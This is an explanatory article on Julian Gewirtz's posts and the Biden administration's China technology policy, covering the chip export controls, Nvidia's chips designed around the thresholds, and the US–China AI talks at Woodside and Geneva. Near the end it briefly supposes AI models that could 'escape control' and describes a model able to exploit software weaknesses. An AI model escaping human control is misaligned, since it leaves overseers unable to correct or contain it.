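# Julian Gewirtz and the Biden administration's China technology policy: chip controls, AI talks and nuclear decisions

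## Who Julian Gewirtz is and which posts he held

Julian Gewirtz is an American historian of modern China who worked on China policy throughout the Biden administration. His last post was Senior Director for China and Taiwan Affairs at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy across US departments. Before that, he was an NSC director for China, a deputy China coordinator at the State Department, and senior advisor to the Principal Deputy National Security Advisor, the second-ranking official on the NSC staff.

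In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Gewirtz changed jobs between these episodes, and other officials led much of the technology work, so assessing his part in them requires knowing who held which post and when.

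Gewirtz came to government from academia. *Julian Gewirtz*, his profile at Harvard's Belfer Center, where he is a fellow, lists a Harvard degree (2013), an Oxford doctorate in modern Chinese history (2018), lectureships in history at Harvard and Columbia, and a post as special advisor in Obama's Department of Energy. His first book, *Unlikely Partners*, is about Chinese reformers and Western economists. His second, *Never Turn Back*, covers the 1980s and came out in 2022, though he had finished it before joining the White House. A Politico profile that September described its main argument as being that Chinese leaders actively considered more liberal reforms in the 1980s before they turned to the present system, and that "Xi's China is not China forever." He has also published a book of poems, including one about a Foxconn worker and poet in Shenzhen who killed himself in 2014.

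### What he argued before he took office

Much of Gewirtz's early writing on technology is about a slogan, *ganchao*, short for "catch up and surpass". His essay *China's Long March to Technological Supremacy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 27 August 2019) traces the phrase from Nikita Khrushchev, who promised in 1957 that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States, to Mao Zedong. Mao adopted the goal and launched the Great Leap Forward, an industrialisation campaign that ended in a famine that killed tens of millions. Deng Xiaoping pursued the same goal through market reform and foreign equipment, and Xi took up the phrase again in 2013.

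Chinese leaders want advanced technology for growth and military strength, but Gewirtz argued from this history that they also want it for its own sake, as final proof that China is a great power again. He concluded that they were "likely to react more forcefully and uncompromisingly than policymakers may expect" if they felt their technological rise was under threat, but he did not conclude that they seek global military supremacy.

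In the essay, Gewirtz used AI, chipmaking, bioengineering and telecommunications as test cases for whether China could move from catching up to surpassing. He thought Chinese laboratories had some advantages: cheap state-backed capital, excellent researchers, close ties between civilian and military work, and fewer limits on experiments with data. He cited the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang as a sign of where the looser limits on data were leading.

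He advised Washington to limit the race rather than compete on every front. Above all, he wanted more public money for research at home. He also wanted closer scrutiny of Chinese investment in American firms, and of the AI laboratories that Baidu ran in Silicon Valley and Google ran in Beijing. He proposed a National Emerging Technology Council in the White House, but not export controls on chips. He called for negotiations with China "as soon as possible" on common rules for emerging technologies, citing Cold War agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on technology four years later.

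The following year, Gewirtz (2020) examined the same problem through trade in *The Chinese Reassessment of Interdependence*. He distinguished three ways Chinese leaders saw economic ties with the United States, as a source of growth, a source of risk, and a source of leverage over others. Growth had come first for decades. Xi put more weight on risk and leverage, and American policy then seemed to prove him right. In 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that bought about a quarter of its components in the United States. President Trump later lifted the ban, but many in the Chinese elite continued to see dependence on American suppliers as a risk.

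According to Gewirtz, Xi had two remedies. The first was to make more at home, and the "Made in China 2025" plan aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in ten core technologies by 2025. The second was to buy from suppliers outside the United States, which had kept Huawei going because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and South Korea's Samsung could still sell to it. Gewirtz drew two lessons for American policymakers. China was still so dependent that coercive measures taken with allies would severely damage its development, but the United States would lose leverage as China got better at making its own technology and finding other suppliers. Gewirtz described this trade-off, which anyone designing a chip control faces, more than two years before the administration acted. He did not resolve it, but called for a "sustainable new balance" somewhere between total openness and total closure.

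By the end of 2020 his tone was harder. In *China Thinks America Is Losing*, Gewirtz (2020) argued that Chinese leaders saw the United States as a declining power lashing out at a rising one, and that Trump's pressure had pushed them to speed up their drive for self-reliance. That drive was proving difficult, he wrote, because China still depended on foreign firms for the cutting-edge semiconductors that AI systems need. He thought that trying to reassure Beijing would look like "cheap talk", and that the United States should instead show it was not in decline, chiefly by acting at home on research funding, immigration, the pandemic and the health of its democracy. It should work with allies to keep its leverage in key areas of trade and leave supply chains that created unacceptable vulnerabilities. It should also negotiate redlines and crisis procedures with China where the danger was greatest,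 such as in cyberwar and the South China Sea. The article does not repeat the 2019 idea of common rules for emerging technologies.

### Four posts in four years

Gewirtz joined the White House in January 2021. ICAS's personnel tracker page *Julian Gewirtz*, last updated on 10 March 2021, lists him as a director for China. He still held that title when Politico profiled him on 28 September 2022, days before the chip controls came out.

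By the end of March 2023, Gewirtz was speaking in public as a State Department official. The Fairbank Center's *Critical Issues Confronting China* (2023), a calendar of talks at Harvard, lists him as Deputy Coordinator for Global China Affairs. He still held that title in November 2023, when Biden and Xi held their summit at Woodside, near San Francisco. His talk was about China's ambitions and influence around the world. That is a different brief from running the bilateral relationship, so it is unwise to assume that he had a central role in preparing the summit.

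The two later posts are harder to date because his biographies give the order of the jobs but no months. Jon Finer was Principal Deputy National Security Advisor in May 2024, when he met a Chinese vice foreign minister (White House, *Readout of Principal Deputy National Security Advisor Jon Finer's Meeting*, 2024), but the date Gewirtz began advising him is not public.

Gewirtz cannot have become senior director before 2024, because two others held the post until then. Laura Rosenberger was the first. In February 2023, Willemyns reported in *Top Biden China adviser steps down from role* that she would leave the next month and that Sarah Beran, a career diplomat, would replace her. Beran was the principal adviser on China to the president and the National Security Advisor until 2024, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Sarah Beran Named as Next President of the National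 Committee*, and then went to Beijing as deputy chief of mission.

| Post | Known dates | Nearest episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Director for China, NSC | January 2021 to at least late September 2022 | Chip controls, October 2022 |
| Deputy China Coordinator, State Department | By March 2023 to at least November 2023 | Agreement on AI talks, November 2023 |
| Senior Advisor to the Principal Deputy National Security Advisor | Not public; after the State Department post | Perhaps the Geneva talks, May 2024 |
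| Senior Director for China and Taiwan Affairs, NSC | Starting month not public; 2024 at the earliest | Probably the Lima statement, November 2024 |

### How the NSC divided the work

Two NSC offices had a claim on technology policy towards China, so job titles reveal less than they seem to about who was responsible for it. Chivvis and Hsia (2026) describe the arrangement in detail in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a history published in March 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They interviewed 33 former Biden officials and checked their accounts against public statements and press reports. They acknowledge that former officials may flatter themselves and that nobody outside China has the internal records that would show how Beijing made its decisions. The history is a good guide to who worked in which office and what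 officials believed they were doing. It deserves more caution on whether the policy worked, since the interviewees were in effect assessing their own work.

Under Trump, a single Asia directorate had covered the region. Biden's team split it into three, one of them for China and Taiwan, and put all three under Kurt Campbell, the new coordinator for the Indo-Pacific. The China and Taiwan directorate coordinated China policy across departments and led the White House's direct diplomacy with Beijing. Rosenberger ran it, and Gewirtz and Rush Doshi were among the directors under her. A separate new Technology and National Security directorate, with Tarun Chhabra as senior director, coordinated policy on technology competition with China. The international economics office kept responsibility for sanctions and the screening of foreign investment. To coordinate the work of these offices, National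 Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called a weekly China meeting of all the senior directors involved.

It appears that Gewirtz took part in technology policy from the China side and that Chhabra's office led on the chip controls. According to his Belfer Center biography, Gewirtz led "work on U.S.-China technology competition" as Director for China. But the Council on Foreign Relations' biography, *Chris McGuire*, credits McGuire, Chhabra's deputy from 2022 to 2024, with having "crafted and implemented" all the administration's semiconductor export controls. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) also included technology export controls in Beran's portfolio as senior director for China. These claims can all be true, because a rule of this kind passes through several offices and a China director can lead his own directorate's work on it without drafting it. Still, the technology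 directorate was formally responsible for coordinating the subject, and McGuire's biography mentions the controls by name while Gewirtz's does not.

One anonymous remark from an admirer suggests where Gewirtz stood in the internal arguments. After Politico reported that many NSC officials were on the hawkish side of the China debate, an administration official contacted the publication to say that "Julian often holds down the other end of the debate." The remark does not describe his position on any particular decision. Politico contrasted him with Doshi, whose book *The Long Game* describes a decades-long Chinese plan to displace American power.

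### "Invest, align, compete"

The strategy these offices served had three parts: invest in American industry and technology, align with allies and partners, and compete with China while avoiding war. The China and Taiwan directorate led the drafting, and other directorates contributed on subjects such as technology. By the end of 2021 it had produced a classified 27-page paper, which Biden himself edited. Secretary of State Antony Blinken presented the main ideas in a speech on 26 May 2022. According to Chivvis and Hsia, the second part was at first about "uniting" other countries behind the United States, until experts objected that many of them did not want to pick a side. In the third part, officials assumed that China would remain a major power under the Communist Party, and they aimed for a steady rivalry managed by both governments rather than a victory. They meant domestic investment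 and export restrictions to strengthen the American position, and diplomacy to keep the rivalry under control.

Critics attacked the approach from both directions. Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar who had worked in Biden's State Department, warned of a zero-sum spiral and wanted clearer rewards for better Chinese behaviour. Matt Pottinger, a former Trump official, thought it was too weak for what he saw as a cold war.

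The administration's China policy closely resembled Gewirtz's last essay before he took office. Both favored renewal at home, work with allies, and limits on the most dangerous parts of the rivalry. The resemblance does not show that he wrote the policy, because he belonged to a group that had largely agreed before it took office. In 2019, Sullivan and Campbell had called for "competition without catastrophe," and Ely Ratner, later a senior Pentagon official, had argued for investment in innovation alongside stronger safeguards for American technology.

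### Since leaving government

Gewirtz is now a senior research scholar at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. He is also a senior advisor at Macro Advisory Partners, a consultancy where Beran became a partner in 2025. His page on the firm's website, *Julian Gewirtz*, lists a senior fellowship at the Asia Society and the non-resident one at the Belfer Center.

He has continued to defend the policy in public. In a June interview, The Wire China's *Julian Gewirtz on Getting China Strategy Right* (2025), he argued for the Biden approach and discussed why Beijing was content to watch the United States dismantle its own sources of strength, a worry similar to that of his 2020 essay. In March 2026 he spoke with Doshi and Rosenberger at the launch of the Chivvis and Hsia history. The announcement, the Carnegie Endowment's *Did Biden Get China Right* (2026), called the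 three speakers "key architects of the administration's China policy".

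## The October 2022 chip export controls and the "small yard, high fence" approach

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on technology with civilian and military uses, restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI systems and the machines used to make those chips. Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. They were an old tool, and the first Trump administration had already worked to keep China from obtaining the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, made by the Dutch firm ASML, that print the finest circuits, but the Biden administration changed the purpose of the controls.

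### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

Earlier policy aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind. Officials called this "n-2", where n is the newest generation, and the limit on what China could buy rose as the technology improved. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, abandoned this "sliding scale" three weeks before the rule came out. He said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Citing the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced Moscow to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, he concluded that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as deny it technology.

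In the Carnegie Endowment history's reconstruction, the reasoning started from the fact that developers train AI models on many chips in parallel. A buyer who can pay for enough older chips, and for the electricity to run them, can therefore match the computing power of a smaller number of new ones. Most officials assumed that China would overcome the cost and energy limits, so a lag of two chip generations would soon cause very little lag in AI. They also assumed that AI capability would rise exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later.

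The administration used the phrase "small yard, high fence" to limit its policy of seeking the largest possible lead, which had no obvious stopping point. Sullivan explained the phrase in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). The yard holds technologies "with deep national security applications" that a competitor could use against the United States or its allies, and the fence is a strict restriction on exporting them. Other commercial technology, including many chips for gaming and electronics, stays open to trade. Sullivan sees no conflict between a small yard and the largest possible lead, since he wanted that lead in only a small number of technologies.

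That test is much harder to apply to an AI chip than to a missile part, because the same chip can be used to model a nuclear explosion or recommend videos. Officials had to set the limit by performance instead, and they disagreed about how high it should be. One former senior official told the Carnegie historians that "small yard, high fence" meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration".

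### The argument inside the government

Tarun Chhabra's technology directorate at the NSC had settled on its approach by the summer of 2021, and a first set of controls was ready by the end of that year, but issuing them took most of another year. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department sided with the NSC. Commerce, the US Trade Representative and above all the Treasury wanted less extensive controls.

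Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever Washington did. They preferred to keep American technology embedded in Chinese systems, because that would give the United States leverage in later negotiations, including over AI. In their view, cutting China off would push it to build its own chip industry, and it might end up both capable and independent. Gewirtz had described this trade-off in 2020. The NSC answered that Xi was already trying to replace foreign chips, so continued sales would help the Chinese military without keeping China dependent.

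Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned towards the Treasury's position. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, recalled in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored approach. Late in Biden's term, Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as "speed bumps". Her remarks are striking because she was in charge of the policy, though several of its defenders claim little more than that it slows China down.

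Chipmakers, including Nvidia, lobbied hard against the controls. Biden sided with the NSC, but the resistance led to a more cautious rollout, with a plan to update the limits each year. China's reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 determined the timing; it "enabled us to pull the trigger", one official said. The Carnegie Endowment's account of the dispute does not name Gewirtz, then an NSC director for China.

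### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the restrictions by citing China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design, including nuclear weapons, and surveillance of its citizens. The bureau issued the rule without prior public comment. The rule combined several kinds of control, each closing a gap the others left.

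Under the chip limit, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its computing power, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Data exchange speed matters because a large training run spreads over thousands of chips that must constantly share results. BIS would presume denial for most applications. A separate control covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems delivering at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet.

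China could get round a ban on chips by making its own, so BIS also added certain chipmaking machines to its control list. Exporters also needed a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary one not on the list, to a plant in China that they knew was making advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" meant roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer. BIS could judge applications case by case for plants in China owned by American or allied companies.

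Most of the world's advanced chips are made outside the United States, chiefly in Taiwan, where an ordinary American export ban would not reach them. BIS reached them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. If a Taiwanese factory uses American design software or machines to make a chip above the threshold, the chip needs a US licence before it can go to China. BIS wrote one version of the rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. It applied a third to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign bodies subject to special licence requirements. They included the National University of Defense Technology and the AI company SenseTime.

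The last part applied to "US persons", which covers American citizens, residents and companies. They now needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China even when the goods involved were wholly foreign. An American engineer servicing a foreign-made machine in a Chinese plant could need one, for example. Earlier restrictions of this kind generally applied only if the person knew that the work contributed to weapons. BIS argued that China had blurred the line between civilian and military industry so thoroughly that people could no longer tell whether their work did.

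BIS expected the controls to add only about 1,700 licence applications a year, nearly all of them for chips and computers. It also let foreign companies keep assembling and testing chips in China for customers elsewhere until April 2023.

### How Nvidia designed around the limits

Nvidia's A100, then one of the standard chips for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, a little over the limit of 4,800. The chip's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both parts of the test and needed a licence. BIS had privately told Nvidia in August 2022 that the A100 and its successor, the H100, needed licences.

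Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800. It computed as fast as the A100, with the same score of 4,992, but Nvidia had cut its links to 400 gigabytes a second. The chip therefore did not meet the second part of the test and needed no licence. A Chinese laboratory lost some efficiency only when it joined many A800s together.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated in essentially the same way as the old score. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800. To stop companies from substituting many smaller chips, BIS added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. A weaker data-centre chip was also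 controlled if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. The H20 fell outside both tests for weaker chips because its TPP was 32 points below 2,400 and its density was below 3.2.

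| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 was less than half as powerful as the A100 for training, but it read its own memory about twice as fast, and the BIS limits did not cover memory speed. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference, which is running a finished model for users. BIS had written its limits mainly with training in mind, and Nvidia built a chip that was good at inference.

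### Did the yard stay small?

The 2023 revision also covered high-performing gaming chips, including Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, and required licences for exports to many countries besides China to stop resale. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and extended controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The following month the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks on the factories that make and package advanced chips.

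That January it also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered licensing system for AI chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. A former official described the idea to the Carnegie Endowment as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". Beyond export controls, the administration had also restricted American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and barred Chinese software from connected cars.

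In a little over two years, a policy that began with one country and the top of one product line became, on paper, a licensing system for the world. Sullivan's defence is that the controls still cover only a small number of chips and that China can buy plenty of others, which is fair if one counts products. Some of the expansion followed from the policy's aim. BIS kept the 4,800 limit while chips improved, so more of them exceeded it, whereas the old sliding scale would have freed older chips from controls as new ones arrived.

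*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, draws on the Cold War precedent of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The article finds the present controls "similarly porous". The parallel is less worrying for the most advanced chips, which very few companies can make, than for chipmaking equipment, where the administration needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

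### Did the controls work?

Defenders of the controls point to China's shortage of computing power. Sullivan says the gap between China's computing power and that of the United States and its partners is "night and day". Critics often cite the cheap and capable models of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as evidence against the controls, but Sullivan says its head would name lack of computing power as his biggest obstacle. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Chhabra, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. He was answering Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Sullivan and McGuire are defending their own work, and Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips.

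Sullivan also argues that Beijing would not be asking Washington to lift the controls if they were failing. But a government might want a restriction lifted because it is costly or humiliating, whether or not it changes who leads in AI. Sullivan says that the story of how chips translate into a lasting lead in AI "is yet to be fully written". Chinese models have stayed close enough to American ones that Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, used a nine-month gap as a working assumption in May 2026. The controls have plainly restricted China's supply of chips, but it is much less clear how much they have delayed its progress in AI.

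The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the controls also did "major collateral damage" to US makers of chipmaking equipment, one of the few parts of the industry where American companies still do advanced manufacturing.

It is even harder to say whether the controls sped up Chinese self-reliance, because that depends on what Beijing would have done without them. Beijing already had that ambition by 2022, when "Made in China 2025" was years old and the ZTE ban had frightened Chinese leaders. But the controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger commercial reason to buy from Huawei.

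In 2019 Gewirtz warned of a forceful reaction from China, but it came later than his warning might have suggested. After the Biden controls, Beijing restricted exports of germanium and gallium, two metals used in electronics, and Sullivan calls the effect "quite manageable". He attributes this limited response to the small yard, which he says signalled that Washington could escalate but was choosing not to. Beijing took the much stronger step of restricting rare earth exports in 2025, after Trump imposed tariffs of 145 per cent. This sequence fits Sullivan's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that China spent those years preparing.

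### Chip policy under Trump

Sullivan had expected Trump to keep the chip controls and was surprised when he loosened them. In April 2025 the new administration went further than Biden by requiring a licence for the H20, but by July it had reversed itself. A former official who had served under both presidents told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that "export controls aren't in vogue"; the trade negotiations came first. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the retreat to fear of Beijing's rare earth controls.

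The larger change concerned the H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's. From 15 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there, and guard against misuse by remote customers. Sullivan says that the H200 belongs inside the yard and that selling it amounts to "solving China's problem for it".

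Chinese laboratories wanted Nvidia's chips, but Chinese regulators stopped them from buying them. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, Gewirtz described this as one of the main ways the Communist Party controls its AI companies. He said the Party restricts their access to foreign computing power because it fears the leverage that would come with it, a worry Beijing did not have when it was reining in its internet companies.

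Both sides of the 2021 argument can cite Beijing's refusal of American chips. The NSC's side can say that Beijing was always going to choose independence, so there was no dependence to preserve, while the Treasury's side can reply that Beijing turns down the chips now because Washington cut it off in 2022.

Chinese companies could also rent the same hardware. A company could use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any, and the existing controls on physical exports did not clearly prevent this. Separately, US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting restricted chips to China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

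Days later the administration restricted the rental route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by 2026 standards. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work among several sites that they run as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file reports, and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion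 Rule, which it had never enforced.

Unusually, the Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule, according to a BIS statement reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Under Biden, the Treasury had argued most strongly for restraint. Now it was pushing past the Commerce Department, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused of acting too slowly on Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi.

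### Gewirtz on choke points

Gewirtz has said less in public about the chip controls than Sullivan or McGuire has. When he, Rosenberger and Doshi spoke at the Carnegie Endowment in March 2026, Rosenberger complained that Trump had made AI chip controls a lower priority, according to The Star's *Trump's China policy lacks strategy and coherence*. The remark it reports from Gewirtz was that Biden and Trump both relied on meetings with China's leader to set the agenda.

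Gewirtz commented most fully that May, in a conversation published as *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* (Schneider and Chow, 2026). He said countries spend a lot of time working out who holds which choke point, but a choke point is "not worth very much" if a government can't find the political will to use it and keep using it. He gave Trump's tariffs as an example and the relaxed chip controls as a possible second. He traced the idea to Mao, who called the atom bomb a paper tiger and held that a people's cohesion and staying power decide wars. Gewirtz thinks Mao was wrong about the bomb but right about staying power, and that Xi has taken the lesson to heart. He worries that American politics is too polarised for either party to sustain a long effort.

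In 2020, Gewirtz expected American leverage to shrink as China learned to do without American suppliers. By 2026, he was describing how Washington could lose that leverage faster if it stopped using a choke point that still works.

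## The Biden–Xi agreement on AI talks and the Geneva meeting

While the Biden administration was restricting China's access to AI chips, it was also asking Beijing to discuss the dangers of AI. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk conversation, Gewirtz recalled that the administration "pushed hard" to put AI safety on the agenda when Biden met Xi, and that Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder". He said the Chinese side disliked having this conversation while competition over AI was intensifying, and was particularly unhappy about the export controls.

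The date of the first American approach is not public. Sullivan did some of the persuading in talks with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. The two built a private channel in 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon and much high-level contact stopped. They met in Vienna in May, Malta in September and Washington in October. Gewirtz confirms that they discussed AI safety but does not say when they first did so or how Wang replied.

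Gewirtz leaves open whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over". He thinks Beijing realized that the world expected the two most powerful countries to show leadership on AI, and that it had little to lose by talking. Events that autumn support this explanation. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, China's own set of principles for the technology. Two weeks before the Woodside summit, China attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed its declaration. Beijing already wanted to help write international rules for AI, so American persistence may have mattered less than Gewirtz's phrase suggests.

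### What the two leaders agreed at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023. According to the American readout, the official summary of the meeting, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese readout listed a government dialogue on AI among areas for cooperation, along with counternarcotics, military contacts and more passenger flights, but did not mention risk or safety in that item. Elsewhere in the Chinese readout, Xi complained that American export controls and investment restrictions harmed China's interests, and said that suppressing China's technology meant holding back its development.

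Only the American text identified a problem for the talks to address. The Chinese text mentioned only a forum, where Beijing could raise the chip controls as easily as the safety of AI models. Neither text set a date or an agenda.

Sullivan and Wang discussed the details in Bangkok in January 2024, including holding the talks that spring. In April, Blinken announced in Beijing that the talks would take place within weeks. When Gewirtz, then at the State Department, says "we" about this period, he means the administration.

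### The meeting in Geneva

Before the delegations met on 14 May 2024, senior American officials told reporters that they were not seeking technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research, and that their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". This limited the meeting to an exchange of views on risk and ruled out the two things Beijing might most have wanted, access to American expertise and relief from the chip controls.

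Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, according to the White House. The other members came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Chhabra's directorate had led on the chip controls and Commerce enforced them, so the Chinese delegates were meeting with officials responsible for the policy they most resented.

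Yang Tao, the head of North American and Oceanian affairs at the foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation. The White House listed officials from the ministries of science and industry, the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and AI services. The Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, whose office Wang directs, also sent a representative. The choice of a regional diplomat to lead such a broad group suggests that Beijing saw the talks at least partly as a way to manage relations with Washington. Neither side's list includes a defence ministry, so the Geneva meeting was poorly suited to settling questions about military AI.

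Both governments called the discussion constructive and reported that they had explained their own approaches to AI risk. Otherwise their accounts differ a good deal, and each omits the other side's complaint. The Americans stressed that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries at every level of development are to benefit from them, and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, Beijing called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in the field.

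The two sides also described the purpose of the talks differently. Washington wanted to keep lines of communication open as part of "responsibly managing competition". Beijing wrote of working towards a global framework and standards with broad support, which China would help write. Neither side announced a joint project or a date for another meeting.

Washington seems to have wanted a narrow conversation about the dangers of AI, while offering Beijing little reason to continue it. It had spent months asking for the meeting, and it sent the official in charge of technology policy at the White House. Some Chinese observers concluded that Washington had held the talks only as a formality, and the limits it set beforehand partly support them, since it had ruled out both cooperation and bargaining. The official record supports Gewirtz on the chip controls, which China raised both at Woodside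 and in Geneva. His remark that Beijing saw "little downside" is also consistent with the meeting, which committed China to nothing.

In Beijing in August 2024, Sullivan and Wang discussed a second round of talks, but it did not take place before Biden left office. Neither government has fully explained why in public. The dispute over chip controls is the most likely obstacle, and by the autumn Beijing also had reason to wait for the result of the American election. The two countries still cooperated on AI elsewhere. Each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly in 2024, and Biden and Xi personally addressed AI and nuclear weapons in Lima that November.

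### From mockery to Mythos

The Trump administration did not want such talks at first. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Gewirtz said that the administration openly mocked the idea of AI safety and that this made a dialogue with China on the subject a "non-starter".

Gewirtz dated the change to the spring of 2026, when the AI company Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos, a model with a powerful ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Officials who had considered dangerous AI hypothetical now had an example of it. Gewirtz was outside government by then and relying on public signals, but the timing supports him, since within weeks both governments were telling reporters that AI would come up when Trump visited Beijing.

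Gewirtz concluded from Mythos that "vulnerability and capability are fundamentally interlinked." American and Chinese models are both improving, and each advance also lets criminals and other hostile users do more with them. He said some people in both countries had "fantasized" about becoming so dominant in AI that safety would matter less. He thinks no lead could be that large, because a country that races ahead is also building tools that could be used against it.

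The obvious reply is that a lead gives time to prepare. Jordan Schneider, the host, made a version of this argument in the same conversation. He said that if Chinese laboratories are nine months behind, they will have a model like Mythos nine months later, when the rest of the world may have repaired its software, leaving China the most exposed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

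But time helps only if defenders use it, and a lead does not protect a country from its own models if they fall into the wrong hands or escape control. Gewirtz's argument is stronger on those dangers than on cyberattacks by a rival state. It is compatible with the chip controls of the administration he served in, since a lead can be worth having even if it is not enough to make a country safe, but it counts against treating a lead as a substitute for talks.

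### What Beijing thinks of the risks

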